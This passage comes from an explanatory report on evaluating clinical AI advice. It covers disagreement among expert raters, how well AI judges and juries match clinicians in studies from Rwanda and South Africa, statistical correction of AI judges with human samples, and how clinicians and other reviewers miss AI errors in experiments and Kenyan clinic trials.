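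Low agreement also occurs outside psychiatry. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated the overall quality of counselling answers. The ICC for a single clinician was 0.15 for the chatbot's answers and 0.05 for the clinicians' answers. Specialists agreed much more in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), where they judged concrete actions, such as ordering a urine test. Their ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate, though two points is a lenient margin and the figure leaves out the actions in between.

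These comparisons favour specific questions, but none of the studies had the same judges rate the same answers with both specific and general questions, so the effect of the question is hard to separate from the effects of the subject and the panel. The two studies may also agree more than they seem to. A physician who is stricter than colleagues about chest pain and more relaxed about rashes has consistent views but an average pass rate, so these differences from colleagues would be part of the 81.8%, not the 2.4%. Neither study had judges rate anything twice, so neither can separate consistent views from passing moods.

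### When disagreement is information about values

Sibony and Sunstein accept that pattern noise reflects people's values, but consider it a problem where the public expects consistency. Two offenders who committed the same crime should not get different sentences because they had different judges, even if both judges were sincere.

Many language researchers argue instead that disagreement often comes from genuine ambiguity, and that in some tasks it persists however many ratings one collects. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises this view. "Perspectivists" go further and want to preserve the range of opinions rather than reduce it to one label.

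Both positions are reasonable for the ministry, at different stages. The adviser needs one rule, because two children with the same symptoms at the same clinic should get the same advice. While the ministry is still deciding how much risk that rule should allow, disagreement among competent doctors shows that the choice is contested. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging also amounts to a choice, one that nobody made deliberately and that may match no expert's idea of good care.

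Many disagreements have nothing to do with values. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer and agreed immediately on 65% of them. Of the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39% were equivalent answers, 36% were clinically insignificant, and only 8% were clinically significant. Questions about what a record contains leave little room for values, so the proportions would probably differ for questions about acceptable risk.

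Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend sorting the criteria by whether they have a right answer. If they do, as with whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, evaluators should find that answer. There may be no right answer to whether the note is complete enough, so evaluators should keep the different opinions. They should decide how to handle disagreements before the ratings arrive, because otherwise they could dismiss an awkward objection as a difference of opinion.

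### What each remedy loses

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Random slips, and differences in strictness if the same judges rate everything | The strength of an objection |
| Majority vote | One judge's isolated mistake | The minority's reason, even when it is right |
| Discussion to consensus | Misreadings and overlooked facts | Independent opinions |
| Repairing the case description | Disagreement caused by missing information | Some resemblance to real, incomplete cases |
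| Reporting the spread | Hidden disagreement about values | A single verdict |
| Acting on the most cautious judge | A danger that only one judge noticed | Good outputs that one judge wrongly rejects |

Averaging works well when judges share a standard but apply it imperfectly. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a study of how appropriately language learners phrased things, reliability rose from 0.69 for one rater to 0.87 for the average of three. For the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that reaching even 0.80 would require averaging scores from about 42 psychiatrists. That average would be precise, but it would not represent a standard that any of them used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes statistical models that researchers use to estimate how severe each essay marker is. A single correction for severity suits a marker who is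 harsh about everything, but it would not suit C if C was lenient specifically about harm.

An average can also drop an objection entirely. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts reviewed AI tools for medical research. One found that a tool failed all four criteria that should have disqualified it and therefore gave it no score, so the "consensus" quality score became the other expert's 59.6.

A majority vote has a similar weakness. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, three clinicians judged each conversation on five dimensions, and they split two to one on a quarter of these judgements. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The vote therefore sometimes discarded a serious warning. Majority voting also makes the label look more certain than it is. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*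 (2026) calculates that if experts match the majority only 60% of the time, even a competent doctor can expect to score about 60% against majority labels. An AI system with the same score may be no worse than the doctors. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends metrics that use the share of experts who chose each answer, so that a two-to-one split counts differently from a unanimous verdict.

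Discussion is more useful when the judges must explain themselves. When judges rating AI advice differ by two or more points, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) requires them to discuss the case and write down the reason for their final score. The doctors' ratings of 1 and 5 would trigger such a discussion. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a long-established alternative, panel members discuss their first ratings and then rate again individually, with no obligation to agree. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings* examined this method for rectal cancer treatment and found that the share of logically inconsistent ratings fell from 5.62% to 2.25% after discussion for decisions before surgery. Discussion can evidently remove mistakes, and the second private rating lets a doctor who still objects say so.

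### Applying the remedies to the asthma case

When the doctors discuss their scores, they find that the one who gave the 5 assumed the clinic had oxygen, while the one who gave the 1 assumed it had none. The ministry checks and finds that the clinic has one working cylinder. The ministry should add this fact to the description the judges read, but leave the adviser's input as the nurse typed it. If it also added the fact to the input, it would be testing the adviser on better information than nurses normally provide.

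The doctors rate the advice again and give it 4 and 2. The average is still 3, although they have resolved the factual part of their disagreement. The clinic has no doctor at night and the journey to hospital is hard, so they still disagree about how much danger is acceptable to avoid that journey. More facts about this child will not resolve that disagreement.

The ministry should therefore report both scores and both reasons. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) similarly recommends publishing the spread of ratings alongside any agreement statistic. For a large sample, the ministry could report the share of outputs that received at least one 1 or 2. That figure would distinguish the asthma advice from the output with two 3s, but the nurse could not use it to decide what to do.

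Following the more cautious doctor would mean rejecting the advice. Rejecting an output whenever any judge objects is attractive when the possible harm is death, but it rejects more good outputs as the panel grows. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, independently of the others, a panel of three rejects 14% of them and a panel of ten rejects 40%. One judge with an unusual standard can have an even larger effect. If the psychiatrists' study had failed every answer that any judge scored 2 or lower for boundaries, C's scores alone would have failed 92% of the answers. Rejecting advice to stay at the clinic also isn't necessarily safer, because it sends more sick children on night journeys.

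A milder version is to let one serious objection trigger another review instead of an automatic rejection. Jafari and colleagues likewise suggest using strong disagreement to prompt human review or more conservative behaviour by the system. For the asthma advice, the review should go to whoever is responsible for care in the district, with both doctors' reasons attached. That person could decide, for example, that a child who still needs oxygen after an hour must go to hospital even at night. The panel could then check later outputs against that rule with a yes/no question. Doctors who think the rule is too cautious or too lax could argue about it openly instead of through their scores.

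## Can an AI model take the place of human judges?

If the district adopts the rule that a child who still needs oxygen after an hour must go to hospital, even at night, someone has to check thousands of the adviser's outputs against it. An AI model could do this for a few cents per output, and HealthBench and PRBench already use AI judges. Studies comparing such judges with clinicians seem to contradict each other, largely because the AI judges had very different information in each study.

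### How an AI judge and an AI jury work

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model given special instructions. The evaluator sends it the original question, the answer to judge and a rubric, often with a few examples that people have scored. The model returns a verdict, such as a score from 1 to 5, and usually a short justification. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, has the judge either choose the better of two answers or score one answer alone. Comparing pairs becomes laborious as the number of systems grows, since ten systems make 45 pairs. Single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the evaluator changes judge models.

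The evaluator can also give the AI judge a reference answer. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o each question, the answer under test and an expert-approved answer, and asked for scores from 0 to 5. These scores followed clinicians' opinions more closely than a count of shared medical terms did, though the clinicians rated only nine answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes newer judges that work through a series of explicit checks before reaching a verdict.

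An AI jury combines the verdicts of several models, by vote or by average, in the hope that their individual biases cancel out. Results are mixed. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI judges in health care, describes an experiment with trivia questions in which a jury of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did alone (a kappa of 0.91 against 0.84). In another study it describes, AI judges rated summaries of patients' notes with the PDSQI-9, and single models with better instructions or training beat the juries. One of these models, o3-mini, reached an ICC of 0.82 with clinicians and took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

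### Five AI judges and six clinicians in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI judges could replace the clinicians who had rated answers to Rwandan community health workers' questions. Six general practitioners had scored about 3,000 answers on 11 criteria, with two of them scoring each answer. When the two differed by more than a point, they discussed the answer until their scores were closer. The five AI judges received the same rubric and four scored examples, but no reference answers or Rwandan guidelines.

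The researchers counted an AI judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if they could be 95% sure that its average score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average.

| AI judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Overall tendency | Effect of length on the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to the clinicians | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | × 1.11 |
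| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Very lenient | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | × 1.98 |

The last column gives the effect of one standard deviation of extra length, which was 1.20 for the clinicians. Three of the AI judges rewarded length much more than the clinicians did, although they were instructed not to.

The best jury, which left out GPT-5 and GPT-OSS, matched the clinicians on five criteria, while a jury that gave all five models equal weight matched them on only one. The researchers had chosen the best jury's weights to fit the clinicians' scores as closely as possible, so it might do worse on new answers.

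Matching the clinicians' average score is also a limited test, because a model that gave every answer that score would pass even if it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. On individual answers, the AI judges and the clinicians agreed weakly, with an average kappa of 0.22, compared with 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and 0.53 between pairs of AI judges. The AI judges evidently shared some opinions that the clinicians did not hold, which helps to explain why combining the AI judges achieved so little.

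Demographic bias is the clearest case. The AI judges gave nearly every answer full marks for avoiding it, while the clinicians marked some answers down. Averaging the AI judges' scores can't correct this, because they all miss the same problems.

Williams and colleagues report that the clinicians had their own bias, favouring answers written by other clinicians, with 2.65 times the odds of a higher score. This preference must be relative, because Rutunda and colleagues found that the raters in this project scored every AI model's answers above the clinicians' answers. The clinicians probably marked human answers down less than the AI judges did, and the figure alone cannot show which of them was too generous or too harsh. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about their whole study, noting that an AI judge may differ from the clinicians because it is closer to the truth.

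Claude, the most expensive AI judge, cost about $0.12 per answer, while the clinicians cost $9.17, at least 75 times as much. Rutunda and colleagues estimated that daily checks would cost more than $13 million a year with human raters paid a tenth of their normal rate. At Claude's price, the same checks would cost less than $2 million. However, four of the five AI judges' scores differed more from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, the language in which the health workers had asked their questions, than when they were in English, although the change was uncertain for Gemini.

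### An AI jury and specialist panels in South Africa

In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion with similar models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3). For each of 300 cases from South African public hospitals, a panel of two specialists studied the full record and agreed on a diagnosis. The panel then scored an AI system's diagnosis of the same patient from 1 to 5 on four points: the diagnosis itself, the alternatives considered at admission, the reasoning, and the patient's safety. The panels also scored 30 diagnoses by ward doctors. The three models formed a jury. Each scored the same diagnoses, and the jury's score was the average of the three. To see how closely specialists agree, a second set of panels rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses.

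The jury was stricter than the first panels, with average scores 0.9 to 1.3 points lower, but it ranked the diagnoses in a fairly similar order. Its rank correlation with the first panels was 0.68 for the diagnosis score (1 means the same order and 0 no relation) and 0.52 for safety. The second panels' correlations with the first panels were 0.40 and 0.29. The 0.40 is very imprecise (95% interval 0.07 to 0.67) because it is based on only 30 diagnoses. Rouillard and colleagues therefore also compared the jury and the second panels on the same 30 diagnoses, and the jury's order was still closer to the first panels' on all four scores.

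To correct for this strictness, the researchers used the diagnoses that people had scored to learn which panel score usually went with each jury score. This calibration removed the average gap.

The paper also reports that the jury missed dangers less often than the second panels. It counts a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another judge rated it at least three points higher. The rate of severe errors was 16.7% for the second panels and 4.2% for the jury. These percentages fit 2 errors among 12 risky diagnoses for the second panels and 4 among 95 for the jury. With 12 diagnoses, the second panels' true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and one fewer error would have halved the published figure. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that an AI jury is safer than a panel of specialists.

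An "error" here also means only a disagreement with the first panel, which was not always right. In one disputed case, the panel gave a low safety score because it thought a tuberculosis diagnosis was missing, but the diagnosis was there. In another, the panel knew a stroke patient's age, which affected the treatment, but the researchers had not given the jury that information.

The three models often made the same severe errors. At least one of them made a severe error in eight cases, and a majority did in five of those. As a result, the jury's severe error rate was slightly higher than that of o3 alone (3.2%).

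### Why the two studies differ

The South African jury had an easier task than the AI judges in Rwanda. Rouillard and colleagues gave the jury the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning, so it mainly had to compare two medical texts. The second panels worked from the same material. The AI judges in Rwanda had to decide for themselves whether an answer left out something important and whether it suited a Rwandan village.

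| | Rwanda | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI judges rated | Answers to health workers' questions | Diagnoses of hospital patients |
| What they could compare it with | A rubric and four scored examples | The experts' own diagnosis and reasoning |
| Human scores | Two clinicians, after discussion | A first panel, and a separate second panel for 30 diagnoses |
| Main test | Average score within 0.2 points | Order of scores and size of errors |
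| Result | Best judge matched on 4 of 11 criteria, best jury on 5 | Jury agreed with the first panels at least as well as the second panels did, once calibrated |

The standards also differed. By the Rwandan standard of 0.2 points, the South African jury would have failed on all four scores before calibration. The second panels would have failed on three, since their averages were between 0.1 and 0.7 points below the first panels'. Qualified specialists might therefore not pass the Rwandan test either. Human agreement was also easier to achieve in Rwanda, where the two clinicians talked before settling their scores.

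Other research also suggests that AI judges do well when they have something definite to check. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether hospital summaries contained particular facts. On one set of summaries, its agreement with the majority verdict of seven physicians (measured by kappa) was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the jury may be no better than one physician, but it is unlikely to be much worse.

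Experts still have to produce the reference answers, as the South African specialists did when they diagnosed 300 patients, but an institution can reuse their work. The jury then scored about 3,000 more AI diagnoses of those patients without another panel meeting. The health ministry could have its panel write a referral plan for each test case, including the transport, and let an AI jury compare the answers from every new version of the adviser with those plans. The jury could not check advice about new patients this way, because nobody would have written plans for them.

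### Criteria that replace the judge's own knowledge

Detailed criteria can partly replace a reference answer. According to Williams and colleagues, the HealthBench team found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 yes/no criteria the team examined. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a process for building medical language models, tested a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, on HealthBench's 29,511 physician-checked cases. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the physicians' verdicts, the model scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another. Physicians disagreed in more than a fifth of these cases, so an AI judge can match their level of agreement and still often be wrong.

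The choice of AI judge also affects the scores. The MeditronFO team graded the model gpt-oss-120b with its own AI judge and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published. On one part of HealthBench, the new scores were 6.4 points lower, but on others they were higher, so no single correction would make the two sets comparable. A hospital that compares products by their published scores needs to check that the same AI judge produced them.

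Farrow and colleagues found that the choice of grader matters less when the criteria are specific. They had three models grade correct and false medical answers. With a general rubric, the more capable models graded much better than the weaker ones. The gap narrowed when the criteria named the relevant facts, because the rubric then supplied what the weaker models did not know. But AI judges can still miss problems that their rubric leaves out, as the experiment with inserted errors showed.

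*MedHELM* (2025), a large collection of medical tests, instead has a jury rate open-ended answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Its developers checked the jury against clinicians on two of the tests, and Williams and colleagues describe the resulting evaluations as equivalent to human ones. The check first removed differences in strictness between raters, and such differences accounted for many of the failures in Rwanda. It also compared the jury with the clinicians' average but the clinicians only with one another, which made the jury's comparison easier because averages are less noisy.

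Some qualities are still hard for AI models to judge, even with simple categories. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which five open models labelled answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the clinicians' labels 98% of the time on agreement with scientific consensus, but 70% of the time on the extent of possible harm and 49% on empathy. Few of the answers were wrong, which makes the 98% less impressive, but the models also identified nearly all of 35 answers that the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The models were small by current standards, and clinicians also often disagree with each other about harm and empathy.

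### Are newer models better judges?

All the AI judges in the Rwandan and South African studies date from 2025, and far stronger models now exist. These newer models may well do better, especially on questions of medical fact, but evidence from another field suggests that greater ability does not always bring better judgement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which have no answer key. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their differences with a partner and scored them again. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt confident had scored one at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and almost all the models scored within the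 range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The test favoured the humans in some ways. The team selected pairs on which researchers held strong opinions, and the researchers had discussed the proposals, while each model judged alone. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Still, these were among the most capable models available in August 2026, and they often failed to predict which proposal experienced researchers would prefer. Hospitals should therefore test a new AI judge on their own material, even if the model does well at other tasks.

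### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

An institution can use an AI judge without trusting it fully. Suppose the ministry's AI judge reads 10,000 of the referral adviser's outputs and accepts 82% of them. On a separate random sample of 400, the AI judge and a panel of clinicians both rate every output. The AI judge accepts 80% of these and the clinicians accept 76%, so the AI judge is too lenient by four percentage points. The ministry subtracts those four points from the result for the large sample:

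corrected rate = 82% − (80% − 76%) = 78%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The clinicians' ratings alone would have given an estimate of 76%. But the AI judge accepted a smaller share of the 400 outputs than of the 10,000, which suggests that the small sample contained slightly worse advice, so the method raises the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are not too high or too low on average, whatever the size of the two samples.

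How much the AI judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with the clinicians. Suppose they give different verdicts on 14% of the 400 outputs. The variance of the corrected estimate, which measures its uncertainty, has one part for each sample:

0.82 × 0.18 / 10,000 + (0.14 − 0.04²) / 400 = 0.00036

The variance from the clinicians' 400 ratings alone is 0.76 × 0.24 / 400, or 0.00046. The ministry would need about 505 human ratings to reach 0.00036 without the AI judge. The 10,000 AI verdicts reduce the variance about as much as 100 extra human ratings would, and they narrow the margin of error from 4.2 to 3.7 percentage points. If the ministry had relied on the AI judge alone, it would have reported 82%, which is probably wrong, with a margin of error of less than one point.

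A refined version gives the AI verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the best weighting would raise the gain to about 210 ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research showing that the basic correction can do worse than human ratings alone when there are very few human ratings. Its software requires at least 15 human-rated outputs, which is a bare minimum.

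The correction also requires the 400 human-rated outputs to be a random sample of the same kind of advice, because an AI judge that is too lenient about asthma may be too harsh about fractures. The ministry needs a new sample for each new version of the adviser, since the AI judge may be more lenient towards one system than another. The method also treats the clinicians' verdicts as correct, so if they all overlook the bus timetable, the corrected figure won't account for it.

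### How much human work an AI judge can save

Having the AI judge read a million outputs would barely improve the ministry's estimate, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 that people rated. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far any such correction can go when the verdicts are yes or no and the samples are random. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, no unbiased method can make the human sample count for more than

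1 / (1 − r²)

times its size, where r is the correlation between the AI verdicts and the human ones. In the ministry's example, r² is about 0.36, so the 400 human ratings can never be worth more than about 620.

Dorner and colleagues then proved that r² cannot exceed one half under a condition that often holds when people test a new and powerful system. The condition is that the AI judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the system under test produces acceptable outputs. AI verdicts can then at most double the effective size of the human sample, so an institution that would need 1,000 human ratings without them would still need at least 500.

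The ministry's example does not meet the condition, because the AI judge agrees with the clinicians on 86% of outputs and the clinicians accept only 76% of the adviser's outputs. The gain is below double anyway. The limit would apply if the adviser improved until clinicians accepted 90% of its outputs and the AI judge still agreed with them on 86%. In experiments on two popular benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw gains above double only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be the case when experts have already supplied the right diagnosis.

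Their paper is also a warning about agreement rates, which developers often cite as proof that an AI judge works. With 86% agreement, the AI judge's acceptance rate could be as much as 14 points too high or too low. If it was too high for one adviser and too low for another, the ministry could choose the worse one even if their true rates were more than 20 points apart.

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, so it does little to reveal rare dangers. If the clinicians found no seriously harmful advice in their 400 outputs, they could rule out only rates above about 0.75%. They would also have no harmful examples for testing whether the AI judge detects harm. The ministry could have clinicians read the outputs that the AI judge scores lowest, in addition to the random sample. Rouillard and colleagues used their jury in a similar way, to pick out ward diagnoses that the AI models'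 own diagnoses contradicted. The lower the jury's safety score, the more often the specialists disagreed with the ward. The clinicians would still need the random sample to have a chance of finding dangers that the AI judge misses.

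## Do people catch the AI's errors when they review its advice in live use?

Some of the referral adviser's advice to nurses will be wrong, whether its outputs are rated by clinicians or by an AI judge, and the child is then safe only if the nurse notices. When researchers planted errors in AI advice to test reviewers, the reviewers caught some but missed many that they were qualified to catch.

One reason reviewers miss the AI's errors is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found in medicine. It can affect even reviewers who are still thinking about the case, because advice can anchor them and lead them to look mainly for evidence in its favour. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have followed. Both appear in the experiments, sometimes in the same people.

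### Experience and training help only partly

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

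These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done on their own, and the correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures. Still, experience clearly reduced the effect, though it didn't remove it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, similarly reports that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. One of the researchers suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation as evidence.

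Training people to use AI may also help protect against its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors in Pakistan took a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, then diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the 44 participants consulted the advice, and that those who received the flawed version scored significantly lower. All of the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

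### Harsh and lenient errors

A reviewer who accepts an AI's wrong recommendation might have accepted it from a colleague too. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithm had. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair grade. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

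When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' grades were off from the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 if it supposedly came from an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and region, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the grades were off by 1.94 points for the colleague and 1.82 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

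The label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under both labels. Teachers left about half of the three-point error in place when the suggested grade was too harsh, and over 60% when it was too lenient. Some of the remaining error may reflect how teachers normally grade, since a teacher might hesitate to give any pupil a 2, and no group saw the exercise without a suggested grade for comparison.

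Although the teachers were, on average, somewhat unwilling to let AI grade pupils, they corrected its harsh grades less than a colleague's. The AI label had the largest estimated effects among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as competent. That explanation is doubtful because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and they report that teachers considered human graders more able in both versions.

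The ministry should therefore not assume that nurses catch every type of error equally well. They might question advice to send a child on a long journey but accept advice to keep the child at the clinic, or the reverse.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

A system that used to work well can also deteriorate, for example after a faulty update. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a system described to them as 96% accurate. Its advice was correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording,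 as another sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted the system to some extent, since anyone who always followed it in the last block would have scored zero. But only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

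Cognitive forcing, a popular remedy, has people make their own judgement before they see the advice. Half of the participants did this and could then revise their answers, but it didn't help. In the last block, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the technique does harm, but it gives no support for relying on it.

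Participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. Participants often answered correctly at first and then changed their answer. Their confidence in their first answers fell even though their accuracy had not, which suggests that they doubted themselves as well as the system when the two disagreed.

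Participants in that experiment never learned whether an answer was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors feedback on each decision in two experiments with a total of 223 participants. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

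| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug's effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Doctors' rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
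| Doctors' rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The doctors reasonably followed the labels at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients. But this limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without the drug. Having few untreated patients can't fully explain the doctors' mistake, because they left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and still thought the drug worked for them.

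The experiments had no group without AI labels, so the AI may have contributed little to the belief in a useless drug. But the labels did cause the difference in ratings between the two groups of patients. Doctors in a real clinic would know more about each patient, but they would rarely see outcomes so quickly or completely. For example, a nurse who follows advice to treat a child at the clinic usually won't find out what would have happened in hospital.

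### When reviewers share the system's bias

Reviewers may also notice a problem and accept it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. A third decided alone, a third received advice from an AI system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and a third received advice from a "fair" version that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned that relying on the one that used gender and nationality could lead them to discriminate.

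Participants followed the fair and discriminatory systems to a similar, limited extent. Even when a system's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed the results. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory system favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair system removed the gender difference but not the preference for Germans. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

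Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants rejected the fair system's advice partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the discriminatory system more often when its advice matched those preferences. They also earned more if the person they chose performed well, so some may have noticed the bias and considered it profitable. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system. Closer attention alone wouldn't solve this, because employers also have to make clear that they want discriminatory advice overridden.

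### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether a tool does more good than harm in ordinary work. The best evidence on that comes from Penda Health, the company whose Kenyan clinics use AI Consult. The audit of the 2024 version, which traced 67 potentially harmful recommendations into the clinicians' final notes, also counted benefits. The tool fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes in 67 records and partly removed one in another 51, or 8.0% of records in all. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully removed, but its detailed results do not.)

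Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, and conclude that they were much more likely to follow harmful advice. But harmful advice that merely endorsed a clinician's own mistake counted as followed if the clinician changed nothing, while following beneficial advice meant changing the notes. The tool led to no changes in 62% of the records. Clinicians' tendency to leave their notes unchanged could therefore explain much of the gap, even if they found harmful advice no more convincing. In 362 records, they kept to a potentially harmful plan although the tool had offered helpful guidance.

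In early 2025, Penda introduced a new version that checks the clinician's entries automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can leave their decision unchanged. Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That means the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

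The raters worked from written notes, so better documentation may account for part of the improvement. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Among patients reached by telephone, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not have it. This difference could be due to chance.

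A later trial in the same network was independent of OpenAI's analysts and followed patients more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned transfer to emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The tool probably improves the decisions clinicians record, but any benefit to patients over two weeks is likely to be modest.

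### How a tool can help people who miss its errors

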